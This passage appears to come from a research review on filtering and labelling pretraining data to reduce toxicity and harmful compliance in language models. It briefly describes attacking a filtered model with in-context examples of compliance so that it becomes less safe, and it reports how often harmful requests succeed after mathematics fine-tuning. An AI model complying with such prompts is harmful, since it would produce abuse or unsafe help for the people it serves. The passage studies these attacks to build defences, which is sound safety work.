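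Filtering made medical refusals easier to teach even though refusing is a behaviour, apparently because medicine has its own vocabulary. The effect of filtering may therefore depend on whether the unwanted material has distinctive words that a filter can find and a model can recognise, rather than on whether the material is knowledge or a tendency. The two explanations lead to the same prediction for biology and for everyday rudeness. They lead to different predictions for slurs, which involve little factual knowledge but have distinctive words, so an experiment that removed slurs token by token could help decide between them.

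*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic than O'Brien and colleagues. It concludes that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. The two views do not necessarily conflict, because such work includes rewriting and labelling text as well as removing it. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the tendency to comply fell when they added explanations and refusals, but not when they only filtered.

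### Supplying the knowledge in a prompt

If a clean model lacks some knowledge of toxicity, the easiest remedy is to put that knowledge in the prompt. This works for facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions whose answers were in the abstracts of scientific papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, even though the models' pretraining data excluded such material.

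By analogy, a developer could give a clean model a short glossary of slurs and coded expressions before asking it whether a text is toxic. None of these studies tried that, or compared clean and unfiltered models with and without a definition of toxicity. A definition would probably help less than a glossary. The Perspective API's definition uses ordinary words such as "rude" and "disrespectful", which a clean model would know from other contexts. The definition can indicate which of the model's existing concepts the developer means, as it did for some models in Schick and colleagues' self-diagnosis tests, but it can't explain a word the model has never seen in training.

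Worked examples have had mixed results. In the Olmo-1B experiment, every model had four labelled examples in its prompt, but recognition still improved with the share of 4chan text in pretraining, so the examples did not close the gap. Examples seem more effective at bringing out bad behaviour. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked a filtered model with examples of compliance, it became less safe without any change to its weights. A few abusive comments in a prompt might likewise lead a clean model to write abuse that it would not write from a description of toxicity alone.

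### Supplying it by further training

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the full labelled training set for each test before measuring how well it recognised toxic text. The gap that remained was 0.9 points on ToxiGen, 1.8 on Social Bias Frames, and 6.9 and 8.6 on the two rounds of DynaHate. For most toxic text, then, a developer can supply almost all of the missing knowledge after pretraining. The harder cases seem to need something that models learn from broad pretraining data. Longpre and colleagues didn't measure recognition without fine-tuning, so a method like self-diagnosis could face a larger gap.

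They found a similar limit with the age of the training text. Models trained on web pages from a different year than the test data did slightly worse on news, tweets and scientific articles, even after fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test data.

Training was not brief in these experiments. It was briefer in the experiment with 3,900 compliant answers and for the anti-expert that Liu and colleagues made from 650 toxic comments, though the anti-expert's base model had already been trained on plenty of abusive text. Together, these two cases suggest that a model picks up a harmful manner quickly. Technical knowledge takes longer, and how much longer depends on the filter. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, Rathi and Radford's model trained on data with tokens removed needed about nine times as much fine-tuning text as their model trained on data with whole documents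 removed.

Labels also seem to work better when they are introduced early. Maini and colleagues compared their full method, which includes unsafe labels in the pretraining text, with an ordinary model for which the labels were added only in instruction training. After the mathematics fine-tuning, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded with the first and about 30% with the second. This comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because the 8% appears to belong to a model that was also trained on the rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons. It is fairer to compare each model with the matching one without labels. Late labels reduced the share of successful requests by about a quarter (from 38.8% to 30%), and early labels reduced it by more than half (from 20.0% to 8.4%).

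Sam and colleagues pretrained one model on only safe text for the first 360 billion tokens, then on safety material for the remaining 240 billion. It was among the safest base models under ordinary sampling. But after fine-tuning on mathematics, the models that had started on safety material earlier stayed safer, and SafeBeam worked best on the model trained with the markers from the first token. A developer who plans to steer a model using its own knowledge of harm would do well to include labelled examples from the start.
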